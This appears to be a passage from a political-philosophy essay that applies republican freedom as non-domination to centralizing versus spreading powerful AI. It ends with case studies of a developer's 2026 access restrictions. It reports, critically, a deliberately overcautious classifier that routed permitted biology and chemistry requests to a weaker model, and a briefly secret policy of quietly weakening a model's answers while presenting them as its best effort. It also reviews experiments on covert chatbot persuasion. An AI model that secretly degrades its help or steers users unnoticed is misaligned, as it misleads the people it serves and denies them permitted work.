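# Public and private domination in the choice between centralizing and spreading powerful AI

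## What are public domination and private domination?

In republican political philosophy, you are dominated when others have the power to interfere in your choices and you do not control that power. Domination is public when the state holds this power and private when anyone else does, such as an employer, a company, a husband or a gang. "Republican" here refers to a tradition that runs from ancient Rome through the Italian city republics to the English, American and French revolutions, not to the American party. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived it as a political theory in the late twentieth century. Its central idea, now called freedom as non-domination, is that a free person has no master.

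The account bears on how societies should handle powerful artificial intelligence because both of the obvious policies give some people power over others. If a few people decide who may build and use the strongest systems, everyone else depends on them, but if anyone can have the systems, everyone is exposed to whatever each holder chooses to do.

### The kindly slaveholder

The more familiar account of freedom is non-interference, which means that you are free to the extent that other people leave you alone. Isaiah Berlin gave this account its best-known modern statement in the lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". He pictured the options in a free choice as open doors.

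Republicans answer with the example of a well-meaning slave owner. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, he mostly leaves his slaves alone, although the law would allow him to whip them for no reason. If freedom is non-interference, his slaves have a good deal of it. Worse, a slave who gradually learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side becomes freer. Few people would want to say that, because the slave is better off but still acts only with his master's permission. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

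In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit adds a doorkeeper to Berlin's image of freedom as open doors. Even if every door is open, a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will is in charge, so freedom requires both that the doors be open and that there be no doorkeeper.

An objection that goes back to William Paley in 1785 is that this is only a roundabout way of asking for *secure* non-interference. On Paley's view, the slave lacks an assurance that the good treatment will last. Republicans care about probabilities too, and Lovett and Pettit (2019) grant in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that protecting someone always comes down to making interference less probable. But the two views differ on which probability matters. Suppose a slaveholder has a 1 percent chance of turning cruel this year, and nothing would stop him if he did. Suppose also that a free woman has a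 neighbor who is as likely as not to wish her harm, but that the law would stop him 98 times in 100. Both the slave and the woman run an overall risk of 1 percent, so someone who looks only at that figure has to call them equally free. Republicans look at the risk of interference *if* the powerful party turns hostile, which is 100 percent for the slave and 2 percent for the woman. They therefore want to limit the master's power, and don't consider it enough to improve his character.

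Non-interference still has some value. A community could have public, faithfully applied rules for the tiniest detail of life, and its members would have little choice even though they had no master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a reason to value non-interference somewhat for its own sake, and reports that republicans have no settled view on how much.

### A power you do not control

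Lovett and Pettit define a person or organized group, A, as free in a choice to the extent that no other person or organized group, B, has an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in it. Conversely, under Pettit's definition of domination, B dominates A in a choice to the extent that B has a power to interfere in it that A does not control.

Interference includes more than force. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts removing an option, replacing it with a costlier one (as a fine does), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Accidents do not count as interference. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, gives the example of a Metro passenger who unknowingly takes someone else's favorite seat, which spoils that person's plans but does her no injustice.

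The power has to exist, though B need never use it. Pettit distinguishes an agent that can interfere with you now from one that might someday acquire the means, and only the first dominates you. This distinction matters for any technology still under development. A company that can cut off your access to a system you depend on has power over you today, but a company that might build such a system in five years does not. That prospect should worry you in proportion to its likelihood.

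Domination comes in degrees, as the phrase "to the extent" indicates. Interference may be more or less burdensome to B, and the power behind it may rest on a passing opportunity, like a mugger's, or on a lasting advantage. Republicans limit their concern to what they call the basic liberties, which are choices such as speech, association, movement and occupation that everyone in a society can exercise at once. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for these liberties, under which people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference.

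The last term to explain is "uncontrolled". Older republican writing uses "arbitrary", which is misleading because it suggests whim or randomness. A slave is still dominated even if he can predict perfectly what his owner will do. "Arbitrary" doesn't mean "unjust" either. Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, which is an unchecked one, from a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a power to do wrong. If the term did mean "unjust", nobody could say who was free without first working out a complete theory of justice. Discretion alone doesn't make power arbitrary. The US Congress gives the Federal Reserve wide discretion, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this doesn't reduce freedom as long as the bank answers to a publicly understood set of goals and permitted means.

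On political theorist Frank Lovett's procedural account, power is under control when it is constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about and that hold reliably even when circumstances change. On Pettit's democratic account, the people under the power must themselves control it, directly or indirectly. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with at least 24 hours' notice. When she asks for the key that evening and Bob refuses, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

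The two answers lead to different conclusions about a case from Lovett, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) quotes. One group in a society has gained power over the others and rules for its own benefit. The others are too weak to challenge it, so they ask it only to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The group agrees because the rules will favor it anyway. By Lovett's standard, domination has declined. In 2010 Lovett even said that apartheid might have stopped being domination if its officials had strictly followed explicit rules, though it would have remained oppressive.

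In this story, a member of the ruling group can no longer have a servant punished because he is in a bad mood, and that is a real change. But the group as a whole still writes the rules as it likes, and the people subject to them have no more say than before. This counts as domination on the democratic reading, while on the procedural reading it has to be classed as some other evil. The democratic reading has its own difficulty, because in a country of millions no single citizen controls the state in any ordinary sense, and Pettit has to explain how a small share in control can protect anyone.

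The difference matters in practice for AI. Terms of service that a company can rewrite at short notice fail both tests. A stable, public and impartially enforced licensing law could pass Lovett's test but fail Pettit's if the people who must live under it had no say in drafting it.

Control also varies in when it takes effect. *Preventive* control blocks interference beforehand, as when a tenant with a chain on the door decides whether the landlord comes in. *Abortive* control ends interference that has begun, as when a patient raises a hand and the dentist stops drilling. *Responsive* control answers interference afterwards. A worker who can take an employer to a tribunal over an unfair dismissal has this kind of control. It counts as control, even though the worker has already lost the job, because the employer has to consider the possible penalty before dismissing anyone. Hamilton quotes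 an early definition of Pettit's in which the dominator can interfere "with impunity and at will", and an employer who expects a penalty for a dismissal cannot act with impunity. Responsive control gives very little protection against someone whom the victim cannot trace or who does not mind the penalty.

### Imperium and dominium

Roman republicans called domination by the state *imperium* and domination by private parties *dominium*. Pettit also uses the terms "vertical domination" for the state's domination of its citizens and "horizontal domination" for domination among citizens.

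The workplace is the standard modern case of dominium. If an employer can dismiss staff at will, staff who speak freely at election time do so only with the employer's permission. Hamilton finds a newer case in advertising and social media algorithms, which let technology companies influence what people think and do while users have few ways to hold anyone to account. To the extent that a contract allows domination, it reduces the weaker party's freedom, even if that party signed willingly. In the interview *What Is Republicanism?* (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2024), Pettit recalls that even Roman republicans condemned the contract under which some foreigners gained passage to Rome by agreeing to serve as slaves.

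Public domination (imperium) can involve little interference, as can a kindly slaveholder's private domination. An empire that is indifferent to a colony may interfere with the colonists less than a government of their own would. Writing before the American Revolution, Joseph Priestley thought the colonists were in servitude anyway, because if Parliament could make them pay one penny, it could make them pay their last.

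Republicans treat public and private domination as threats to the same freedom because their definition of domination applies to whoever holds the unchecked power. A worker who escapes a domineering employer but falls under an official with the same unchecked powers is still dominated. This view sets republicans apart from classical liberals such as Jeremy Bentham, who held that every coercive law takes away some liberty, and whose successors held that what an employer does under a freely signed contract takes away none. For republicans, a law need not make people less free if they control it, and it may make them freer by restraining private masters. This is how a theory of freedom can favor having a state. But as Pettit observes, any state able to protect its citizens from one another probably has enough power to dominate them. Making private power more equal does not by itself solve the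 problem, since two equally matched parties may each hold uncontrolled power over the other.

### Centralizing and spreading AI

Centralizing AI means having fewer people or organizations decide who may build, hold or use powerful systems. Proliferation is the spread of such systems to many independent holders. The most thorough way to spread a model is to publish its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models of its time, can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access.

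People who call AI "concentrated" may have quite different things in mind. An online essay, *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, separates three:

- development, or how few organizations build the leading models;
- service provision, or how few organizations host the models and offer access to them;
- control, or how few people decide what the systems actually do.

A single developer might license its model to hundreds of hosting companies, whose customers give the systems millions of different tasks. Development would then be fully concentrated, but control would be widely spread. At the other extreme, every major system might obey the direct orders of one president. According to the essay, development was becoming concentrated and services were probably consolidating, while control remained diffuse.

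A commenter on the essay objected that the three form a chain, because whoever builds or hosts the systems can cut everyone else off and would probably do so once the systems became powerful enough. The reply was an analogy with Amazon, which owns the servers it rents out but depends on its customers for revenue, so it lets them run whatever software they like. Contracts and law might restrict it further.

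On the republican definition, whether the host dominates its customers depends largely on which of these restraints is at work. If customers can easily take their business elsewhere, or a court will enforce their contract, the host is restrained by something other than its own will. If the host leaves them alone only because that currently suits its plans, they are free only in the way a kindly master's slave is, and a survey of who currently sets the tasks would not reveal this. The reply also conceded that the government might have had real control all along, since it could nationalize the industry by passing a law. A government with the authority to do that already has the power, and whether it dominates anyone depends on who controls it.

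AI can be centralized without the state. If three firms build and host every leading model, AI is as centralized as it would be under a government ministry. A law that keeps newcomers out may increase those firms' power while reducing the number of other people who can do harm.

Proliferation can also reduce domination for some and increase it for others. Suppose a hospital relies on one firm's model, and the firm can raise the price or withdraw the service at will. If a rival publishes an open-weight model of about the same strength, the hospital can run its own copy, and the firm has less power over it. But an employer could use the same model to monitor every keystroke its staff make, and a swindler could use it to deceive thousands of people at once. The staff and the swindler's targets would then be subject to power that they did not face before and do not control.

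A person may have reason to fear both the few companies that hold powerful AI and the many strangers who would hold it if the companies did not. Can that fear of private domination justify concentrating the power in public hands?

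## Why would a theory of freedom call for a state at all?

Republicans faced the same difficulty long before AI, when they had to decide whether to accept a state. People have always been able to rob, threaten and cheat one another. The usual remedy gives one body overwhelming force, and that body can then do these things to everybody. As noted in a review of Pettit's book *The State* in Books & Ideas (2025), the state needs a justification because social life without law, territorial sovereignty or centralized violence is at least conceivable.

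In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit defends the state by appealing to freedom itself. Many people instead accept the state as a restriction on freedom that is justified by the safety or prosperity it brings.

### Pettit's argument

Put into numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People who live together can interfere in one another's basic liberties, and some are strong, rich or numerous enough to do it whenever they like.
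2. If the strong hold back only because they are well disposed, they still dominate the weak.
3. The weak are therefore free only if something other than the goodwill of the strong protects them. A shared law can do this by defining the basic liberties and penalizing people who invade them.
4. To protect everyone on equal terms, a society needs a body that can make law, tax and punish, and that overrides its rivals. That body is a state.
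5. A state with these powers can interfere in anyone's choices.
6. A power of interference does not dominate people who control it.
7. Citizens control the state when they have equal shares in directing it and stand ready to resist if it ignores them.
8. A state under such control therefore protects its citizens from one another without dominating them.

*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) describes a division of political labor in which the state protects citizens from one another and the people protect themselves from the state.

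The law in step 3 defines and defends the basic liberties. It has to define them because people can all exercise them at once only if some rule sets where one person's liberty stops and another's begins. But Pettit doesn't think the law must always defend them, since social norms or the prospect of being shunned may be enough to stop a rich neighbor from using certain powers. So even on Pettit's account, the state need not act against every private power that worries someone.

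Step 7 is the hardest to defend. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit starts from a private arrangement like the one in which Bob keeps Andrea's key on her terms. But citizens did not create the state or agree on its terms, and each of them is only one of many people under it.

Pettit has an answer to each of these differences. The world is already divided into states, and if one gave up its power, others would soon take over its territory, so citizens can sensibly complain only about how their state acts. Nobody can demand more than an equal share of control, because a larger share would give them power over their fellow citizens. And citizens don't have to agree unanimously on the terms, as long as they all have equal access to a system of influence that pushes the state in directions that anyone willing to live with others as equals can accept.

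By Pettit's test, citizens have enough control if they can regard an unwelcome decision as "just tough luck". Suppose a zoning decision lowers the value of your house. You can treat the loss like hail damage if the decision came from a process that you control as much as anyone else does, but you have reason to resent it if officials could simply have picked on you.

Pettit rejects two simpler tests. A right to leave is not enough, because every patch of land belongs to some state, and if all states dominate their members, emigrants can only choose which state dominates them. Majority rule alone is not enough either, since it can subject the outvoted to a will they do not share.

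### Locke's lions

In section 93 of *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), on absolute monarchy, Locke described the position of people who accept the first four steps and stop there. He grants that an absolute king's subjects have laws and judges to settle their quarrels with one another. But Locke says the owner of working animals also stops them from injuring one another, since the owner profits from their labor. When the subjects ask what protects them from the king, the king's defenders treat the question as a crime. Locke compares people who think this arrangement is good to fools who take care to avoid polecats (relatives of the weasel that raid henhouses) and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

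Locke wanted a government to protect people from one another, but he objected to a ruler who is exempt from the law that binds everyone else.

A ruler's good character doesn't make the subjects free, any more than a kindly owner makes a slave free. Pettit applies this point even to expert, public-spirited rulers, like those in the political theorist Daniel Bell's defense of a "China model" of government by merit. A virtuous ruler is more reliable than one who happens to feel kind, but can still weaken on occasion or change over the years, and power tends to corrupt. The same objection would apply to an AI regulator staffed entirely by capable, decent people if nobody outside the agency could check it.

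### Could the people become the master?

On Pettit's account, the people keep the lion in check. Simpson's objection is that this makes the people a lion too.

Voting alone can't control a government that is prepared to ignore the result. Pettit therefore relies on the people's readiness to resist through protest, civil disobedience and, as a last resort, revolution. But Simpson argues that a people strong enough to bring down a government is also strong enough to crush any one person. Republican freedom is then impossible, because the people dominate each citizen if they have this power, and the state does if they lack it.

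An older puzzle lies behind this. The political theorist Keith Dowding named it the coalition problem in 2011. For any person at any time, some group of others could stop her from doing what she wants if they joined forces. If that is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated, and it makes no sense to call domination an injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now call this the problem of "cheap domination".

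Pettit and the philosopher Christian List responded to this problem in 2011 by arguing that a group dominates only if it is organized to form common aims and act on them. The students in a lecture hall could drive out the professor if they all chose to, but they do not dominate the professor because they have no such organization.

Simpson noticed that Pettit can't consistently give this answer. The citizens who would rise against a tyrant aren't organized in that way either, yet Pettit needs them to have the power to resist before anyone has risen. Simpson agrees that people can have such power before they organize. Holidaymakers on a beach who see a swimmer in trouble may be able to save him by forming a human chain, even though no chain exists yet and none of them could do it alone. Simpson calls such a collection of people a team. A team of potential attackers would have power before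 it organizes for the same reason.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. All three are kind. The slave would still be wise to flatter them, and nothing restrains them except their own kindness, which republicans say is never enough. Simpson's real counterpart is a Dalit (a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system) who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. If all the villagers came to reject caste, he would draw water without thinking of danger, but only their new attitude would protect him.

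Lovett and Pettit reply that a team needs more than members who could act together. They describe a woman who runs through a city park every evening. Many people live near her route, and any two of them would be strong enough to overpower her. Suppose two of them, picked at random, would both like to attack her. They still can't do it together unless each knows that the other wants to and both know of some plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a reasonably healthy society, even sounding out a neighbor about an assault is risky. Domination requires a present ability, so the two don't dominate her if they might become able to attack her together but can't yet.

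Lovett and Pettit call a group a "capable team" if it meets both conditions and so lacks only the wish to act. Simpson's three masters dominate the slave if they understand one another well enough to act as soon as two of them want to, but the story leaves out whether they have that understanding. In Lovett and Pettit's own example, a Black customer enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, and every white customer knows that if one of them orders him out, the rest will help. The white customers dominate him even if none of them says anything.

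In 2022 Lovett made the same distinction between a merely possible team and a latent one, whose members have worked out how to coordinate or are about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the professor with a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the restroom. A student who charged the lectern could not count on anyone to follow, but a diner who told the man to leave could count on the other diners and the staff for support.

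Lovett and Pettit answer Simpson's particular charge about the people as a whole by arguing that a team may be capable of one thing but not another. In a healthy democracy, everyone knows that protesters against an unconstitutional act will find support, and civic groups know how to organize it. But the same citizens would condemn someone who tried to raise a mob against a neighbor. Lovett and Pettit admit that the people may fail to become a capable team even against the government, where the authorities intimidate them or where they are too apathetic.

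Lovett and Pettit are right that domination isn't inescapable, since a group needs more than numbers to act together. They are less convincing on whether a people able to resist its government is safe to live among, since the white customers in the café were citizens of a constitutional republic. Daniel Guillery points out in *Domination and Enforcement* that citizens who are ready to defend good government have to interpret what it requires. If most of them came to think that it required action against some minority, they would still have their networks and their habit of acting together.

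Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on civic virtue, and so rejects the republican rule that only an external check can make a person free. Lovett and Pettit come closer to this view than they acknowledge. On their account, a would-be ringleader fails because the neighbors would be appalled. That reaction is an external obstacle for the ringleader, but for a minority facing everyone else, it is hard to distinguish from the neighbors' decency.

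The reply also assumes that strangers find it hard to coordinate. People who share a grudge usually can't find one another or agree on a plan. An AI system that introduced them and drew up the plan would solve both problems, and could turn merely possible teams into latent ones. It could do the same for citizens who want to resist their government.

Simpson allows in passing that machines without a will might one day protect people, so that nobody would have to depend on others at all. Pettit considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens would wish, and gives two reasons against it. The first is that no robot could keep the law up to date as technology and people's interests change. That prediction looks less safe as AI improves. The second is that, however good the robot is, somebody has to decide to install it. If later generations cannot reopen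 that decision, they live under the will of the people who made it.

### Would angels need a state?

In a passage of *On the People's Terms* that Guillery quotes, Pettit disagrees with James Madison's claim that no government would be necessary if men were angels. Even if everyone in a society without a state were moral, left other people's liberties alone and helped anyone in need, the poor and the weak would still depend on the rich and the strong choosing to keep behaving well. By step 2, that dependence is domination, and a state could end it by taking that choice away from the strong. If this is correct, people need a state however good they are, simply because some are more powerful than others.

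Guillery thinks the state can't provide what this argument requires, because nothing restrains the state itself as it restrains the powerful individuals and companies on its territory. It would improve on the society of angels only if citizens had unconditional control over it, meaning control that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to cooperate. No citizen has such control, since a person whom the state singles out for persecution can stop it only if many others choose to help. The angels would also help a neighbor attacked by someone powerful, so the citizen is no better protected than they are.

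Guillery argues that constitutional safeguards don't stop the state from dominating people. Separated powers and bills of rights can stop individual officials from using the state for their own ends. But Pettit holds that the state is itself an agent, which may dominate people even when none of its officials does, as when a judge has no choice but to impose a harsh sentence. Safeguards make it less likely that the state will persecute a minority, but if enough officials and voters wanted to, they could override or repeal them. In Guillery's view, a constitution therefore mostly lowers the probability of persecution, and republicans dismissed a low probability of harm as irrelevant in the case of the slaveholder with a 1 percent chance of turning cruel.

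So the case for the state has to rest on facts about people. Guillery's version of it works with various ideas of freedom. Where goods are scarce, some people will restrict the freedom of others if left to themselves. The best workable protection against them includes a state that holds exclusive power to enforce its rules. Such a state can take away less freedom than it saves, so the best workable arrangement for freedom includes a state. Guillery finds this argument plausible but doesn't claim that any existing state is justified, and recommends that people regard state enforcement with "some ambivalence" even where they need it.

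Republicans can concede the point about angels without losing much. By Guillery's own account, Pettit doesn't put much weight on it and also has an empirical argument, which Guillery does not dispute. Republicans can add that public institutions help ordinary people coordinate in a way that scattered goodwill can't. When a government cancels an election or defies a court, everyone learns at the same moment that it has broken the rules, and protesters know when to act. A constitution thus helps provide the common awareness and the plan that Lovett and Pettit say a people needs. But this too is a claim about how people behave, so it fits Guillery's view that the argument has to rest on such claims.

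The concession does change what a defender of public power has to prove. If freedom required a state by definition, there would be a standing presumption in favor of the state's protection. An empirical case creates no such presumption, so the defender has to show that each new power would do more good than harm. The argument doesn't support a power that responds to a small danger, or to one that a gentler remedy could address.

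### Does the state create the private power it restrains?

Guillery and Pettit both treat strong private parties as existing before the state. Kinna and Prichard (2019), in *Anarchism and non-domination*, argue that the state helped create them. They draw this argument from the nineteenth-century anarchists, who used the republican language of masters and slaves against republicans.

Pierre-Joseph Proudhon wrote that when slavery ended, the owner "lost the man and kept the land". The freed slave had no land or tools, so had to become a tenant and pay to use someone else's. Leo Tolstoy made the same point about a slave owner who can no longer send his slave John to clean out the cesspool, but still has his money and can choose among hundreds of Johns who need it. Mikhail Bakunin called wage labor legally voluntary but economically compulsory. In each case, the state enforces property laws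 that give one person power and leave the other dependent.

This bears directly on step 4. One of Pettit's reasons for wanting a state is that without one, wealth and power collect in fewer and fewer hands. Kinna and Prichard answer that wealth concentrates because of a particular kind of ownership, which lets owners exclude everyone else and keep what other people's work produces. Without that kind of ownership, they say, Pettit would need some other reason for a state. They also object that Pettit compares living under states to living under gravity or the laws of physics, and private property to the natural environment, which excludes two human institutions from debate from the start.

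The anarchists still proposed rules. Proudhon wanted people to hold things by using them. Individuals and groups would negotiate the terms democratically and keep them open to revision, within a federation that had a constitution but no sovereign center.

Lovett and Pettit reply for the republicans that people and organized groups dominate, and that laws and customs dominate only in a derived sense, by giving people and groups the means to dominate. An anarchist can accept this and still want to change the laws. The more important republican reply is a proposal to keep private property but prevent it from making anyone a master, through progressive taxes or a basic income for everyone. Kinna and Prichard respond that redistribution merely lets the poor dominate the rich. That does not follow on the republican definition, because taxpayers are dominated only if they lack an equal share in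 controlling the state that taxes them.

The anarchist alternative also lacks an enforcer. When two groups can't agree on who may use a workshop, the weaker group must rely on the stronger one's goodwill unless some body can impose a decision. But a body that can impose decisions on everyone has much of what makes a state dangerous. Kinna and Prichard say that they are not setting out the alternative in detail. Their article therefore gives a strong reason to examine what existing states do, but a weaker reason to expect that people would be freer without states.

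The argument about property applies to AI with little change. A frontier developer can exclude others from its model because it keeps the weights secret and because courts and police protect its data centers, contracts and trade secrets. The state therefore already helps maintain that power. A government that wanted to reduce it could change what the company is entitled to withhold, which may require less new authority than creating a ministry to decide who gets to use AI.

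### What the argument would require for AI

Pettit's argument, amended in this way, supports public power when private parties can dominate people, when milder protections would fail, and when the people under the new power control it. Anyone who wants to centralize AI on these grounds has to show that all three conditions hold for AI.

To show domination, we have to say who could interfere with whom, and in which basic liberties. A swindler whose AI system can already deceive thousands of people has the power to interfere with them. A stranger who might one day join with others to build something terrible does not have that power yet, just as two random neighbors do not dominate a runner in the park merely because they could team up against her. The case for precautions against the stranger therefore has to rest on how likely and how bad the harm would be.

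Justifying state control over who may own powerful AI also requires an argument that the state's existing powers are inadequate. Most people already live under a state that punishes fraud and assault, no matter who commits them or with what tools. Step 4 explains why someone must have the power to punish these acts, but not why the same body must decide who may own the tools. That would require showing that AI poses a danger penalties can't adequately address, because the culprits are untraceable or indifferent to punishment, or because the harm would be too great to remedy afterwards. It would also require showing that potential victims couldn't protect themselves with their own AI.

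The new public power, Locke's lion, is also a drawback, and so is any private power that comes with it. For example, a licensing law can keep newcomers out and strengthen the companies already there.

Finally, the people under the power must be able to control it, by resistance if all else fails. A government that can use AI in place of soldiers and clerks has less reason to fear that people will refuse to cooperate. A further problem is that Pettit's equal shares of control belong to the citizens of a state. If a single country controlled the strongest systems, people everywhere else could be in the position of the American colonists under Parliament, even if that country's voters firmly controlled their government.

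## Do the companies that control the strongest AI dominate the people who depend on it?

Frontier developers are the obvious candidates for private domination through AI. A company can dominate people in the republican sense because it is an organized group that can form aims and act on them. But it may have great power over some of a person's choices and none over others, so it helps to examine each power separately and ask who can block or end its use, or hold the company accountable afterwards.

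In the case of advertising and social media algorithms, Hamilton argues that users lack "antipower", Pettit's word for some power over those who have power over them. The philosopher Jonne Maas reached a similar conclusion in *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2022), using the example of software that predicts risk. The people it affects depend on its developers and operators, and have no good way to hold either to account. Maas treats this partly as a design problem, and argues that outside auditors should inspect such systems and that developers should build them so that the people affected can contest the results.

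Both wrote mainly about narrower systems than those frontier developers now sell. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a more recent case because it made several contested decisions about access in 2026 and explained them publicly.

### Refusing and withdrawing access

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company thought it too dangerous for general release. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so they could repair their own software first. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations got access.

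In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic would add about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries once each had met its security requirements. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools of this kind. With the expansion, roughly 200 organizations chosen by Anthropic would have the model.

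Turning someone away isn't always interference. A bakery that decides against opening a branch on your street takes away no option you had. Likewise, a water company outside Project Glasswing never had Mythos Preview to lose, and may even have been safer because criminals couldn't get it either. But if two security firms compete for the same clients and Anthropic admits only one, the other has a worse chance of staying in business because of a decision it had no part in. Any organization that hopes to get in also has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, even if Anthropic would never hold a grudge. Republicans see this kind of deference in the slave who studies his master's moods. *Expanding Project Glasswing* mentions no outside body that a rejected organization could appeal to.

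Withdrawal is a clearer case of interference, because it removes an option that people already have and may have built plans around. On June 9, Anthropic gave the public access to Claude Fable 5, a version of the same class of model with added restrictions. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that complying required it to disable Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for every customer. By its own count, the company had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. It later restored access.

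The government forced this shutdown, and its order raises separate questions about public power. But the shutdown also showed that a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off everyone at once, and a customer halfway through a project can't block or reverse the decision. How much power this gives the developer over a particular customer depends on what the customer can use instead. Anthropic's other models stayed available that day, so people who used Fable 5 to draft letters lost little, much less than people whose work only the strongest model could do.

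### Changing what a model does

A developer can also change what customers get without cutting off their access. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it used separate AI systems, called classifiers, to look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Anthropic sent the requests they flagged to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. It said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but admitted that it had deliberately made the classifiers overcautious. For the time being, most biology and chemistry requests would go to the weaker model.

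A biologist may find this infuriating, but at least knows about it and can take the question elsewhere. But Anthropic also disclosed in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety and abilities, that it would not tell users when it weakened Fable 5's help with building advanced AI. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. The methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

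Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as interference, and a deliberately weakened answer that looks like the model's best effort misrepresents what the user is getting. Secrecy also leaves users with no control over the interference, because they can't refuse a weakened answer in advance, stop it partway or complain about it later if they never find out. Applying the policy to a small share of traffic limited how many people it affected, but didn't protect an engineer who was one of them.

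Researchers protested within hours of the release, and Anthropic backed down about a day later. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the company's apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible, so these requests would also go openly to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

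Public anger gave users some responsive control over Anthropic's policy, but would have given them almost none if the company had kept the policy secret. Pettit allows that fear of other people's disapproval can restrain the powerful, and Anthropic plainly cared about the reaction. However, the protest depended on Anthropic having disclosed the policy, and on critics whose opinion mattered to the company. Goldman's report quotes a former White House adviser, a former Anthropic researcher and the heads of well-known research projects. A small firm in another country that noticed its answers getting worse would have struggled even to prove it.

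Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thought the reversal left the main problem untouched. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he wrote of Anthropic that "the problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make", not that they had decided badly. He accepts that many people at the leading companies are thoughtful and that the dangers are real, but answers that "good intentions are not a governance system", the same objection a republican would make to a kindly slaveholder.

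The policy also gave Anthropic an advantage over the people it restricted. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that the company would keep using its best model for its own AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up AI development by those most willing to break its rules. Even if that was its only reason, it was making a decision in which it had a commercial interest.

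### Steering users unnoticed

Hamilton worries most that algorithms can shape what people think and feel without their noticing. In one example, an experiment on Facebook, researchers showed some users more positive posts and others more negative ones, and the users' own posts shifted in the same direction. Hamilton concedes that later research has eased some fears about social media, but argues that this hardly matters, because a company that could influence people this way has power over them even if it never does.

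This argument still needs evidence about what happens when someone tries to change people's minds secretly, because domination requires an ability that exists now. If a company tried its best to change your mind this way and failed, it would not have that power over you.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran that test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups, all of which used a chatbot for eight weeks. In the first group, whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot quietly argued against the person's existing view. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group did too, but then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

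Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

Open persuasion by AI is clearly powerful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems changed minds more reliably than champion debaters and professional canvassers, apparently because they could produce so much information so fast. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

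But people have more control over this kind of persuasion, because they can see that the chatbot is arguing with them and can close the window. Velez and colleagues argue that because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracy. Honest arguments also don't count as interference on Pettit's definition, since they neither remove an option nor misrepresent one. The persuasion that users can't see, and so can't stop, had only a weak effect in this experiment.

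Disclosure can weaken open persuasion as well. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covered 60 political issues in Britain, chosen because AI had proved persuasive on them before. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them, and showing them the exact instructions, made it less persuasive on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. A simpler label had little effect. A company that has to publish its chatbot's instructions therefore loses some influence, which supports Hamilton's proposal that users should be able to see why an algorithm makes a recommendation to them.

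The covert experiment tested only one economic policy, on which people may already have had firm opinions. A chatbot might be more persuasive about an unfamiliar candidate or a choice between two brands of insurance. A very small effect could also decide a close election if it reached the whole electorate, although a company that pushed everyone in the same direction could only convert those who disagreed to begin with. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence that the results of persuasion studies carry over to the real world, even though any political campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology.

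This evidence gives only weak support to the claim that AI companies secretly control their users' political beliefs. The hidden limits on Fable 5 are a better example of covert power, because this interference harms an engineer who gets a worse answer even if it doesn't persuade her of anything.

### Setting terms for dependent businesses

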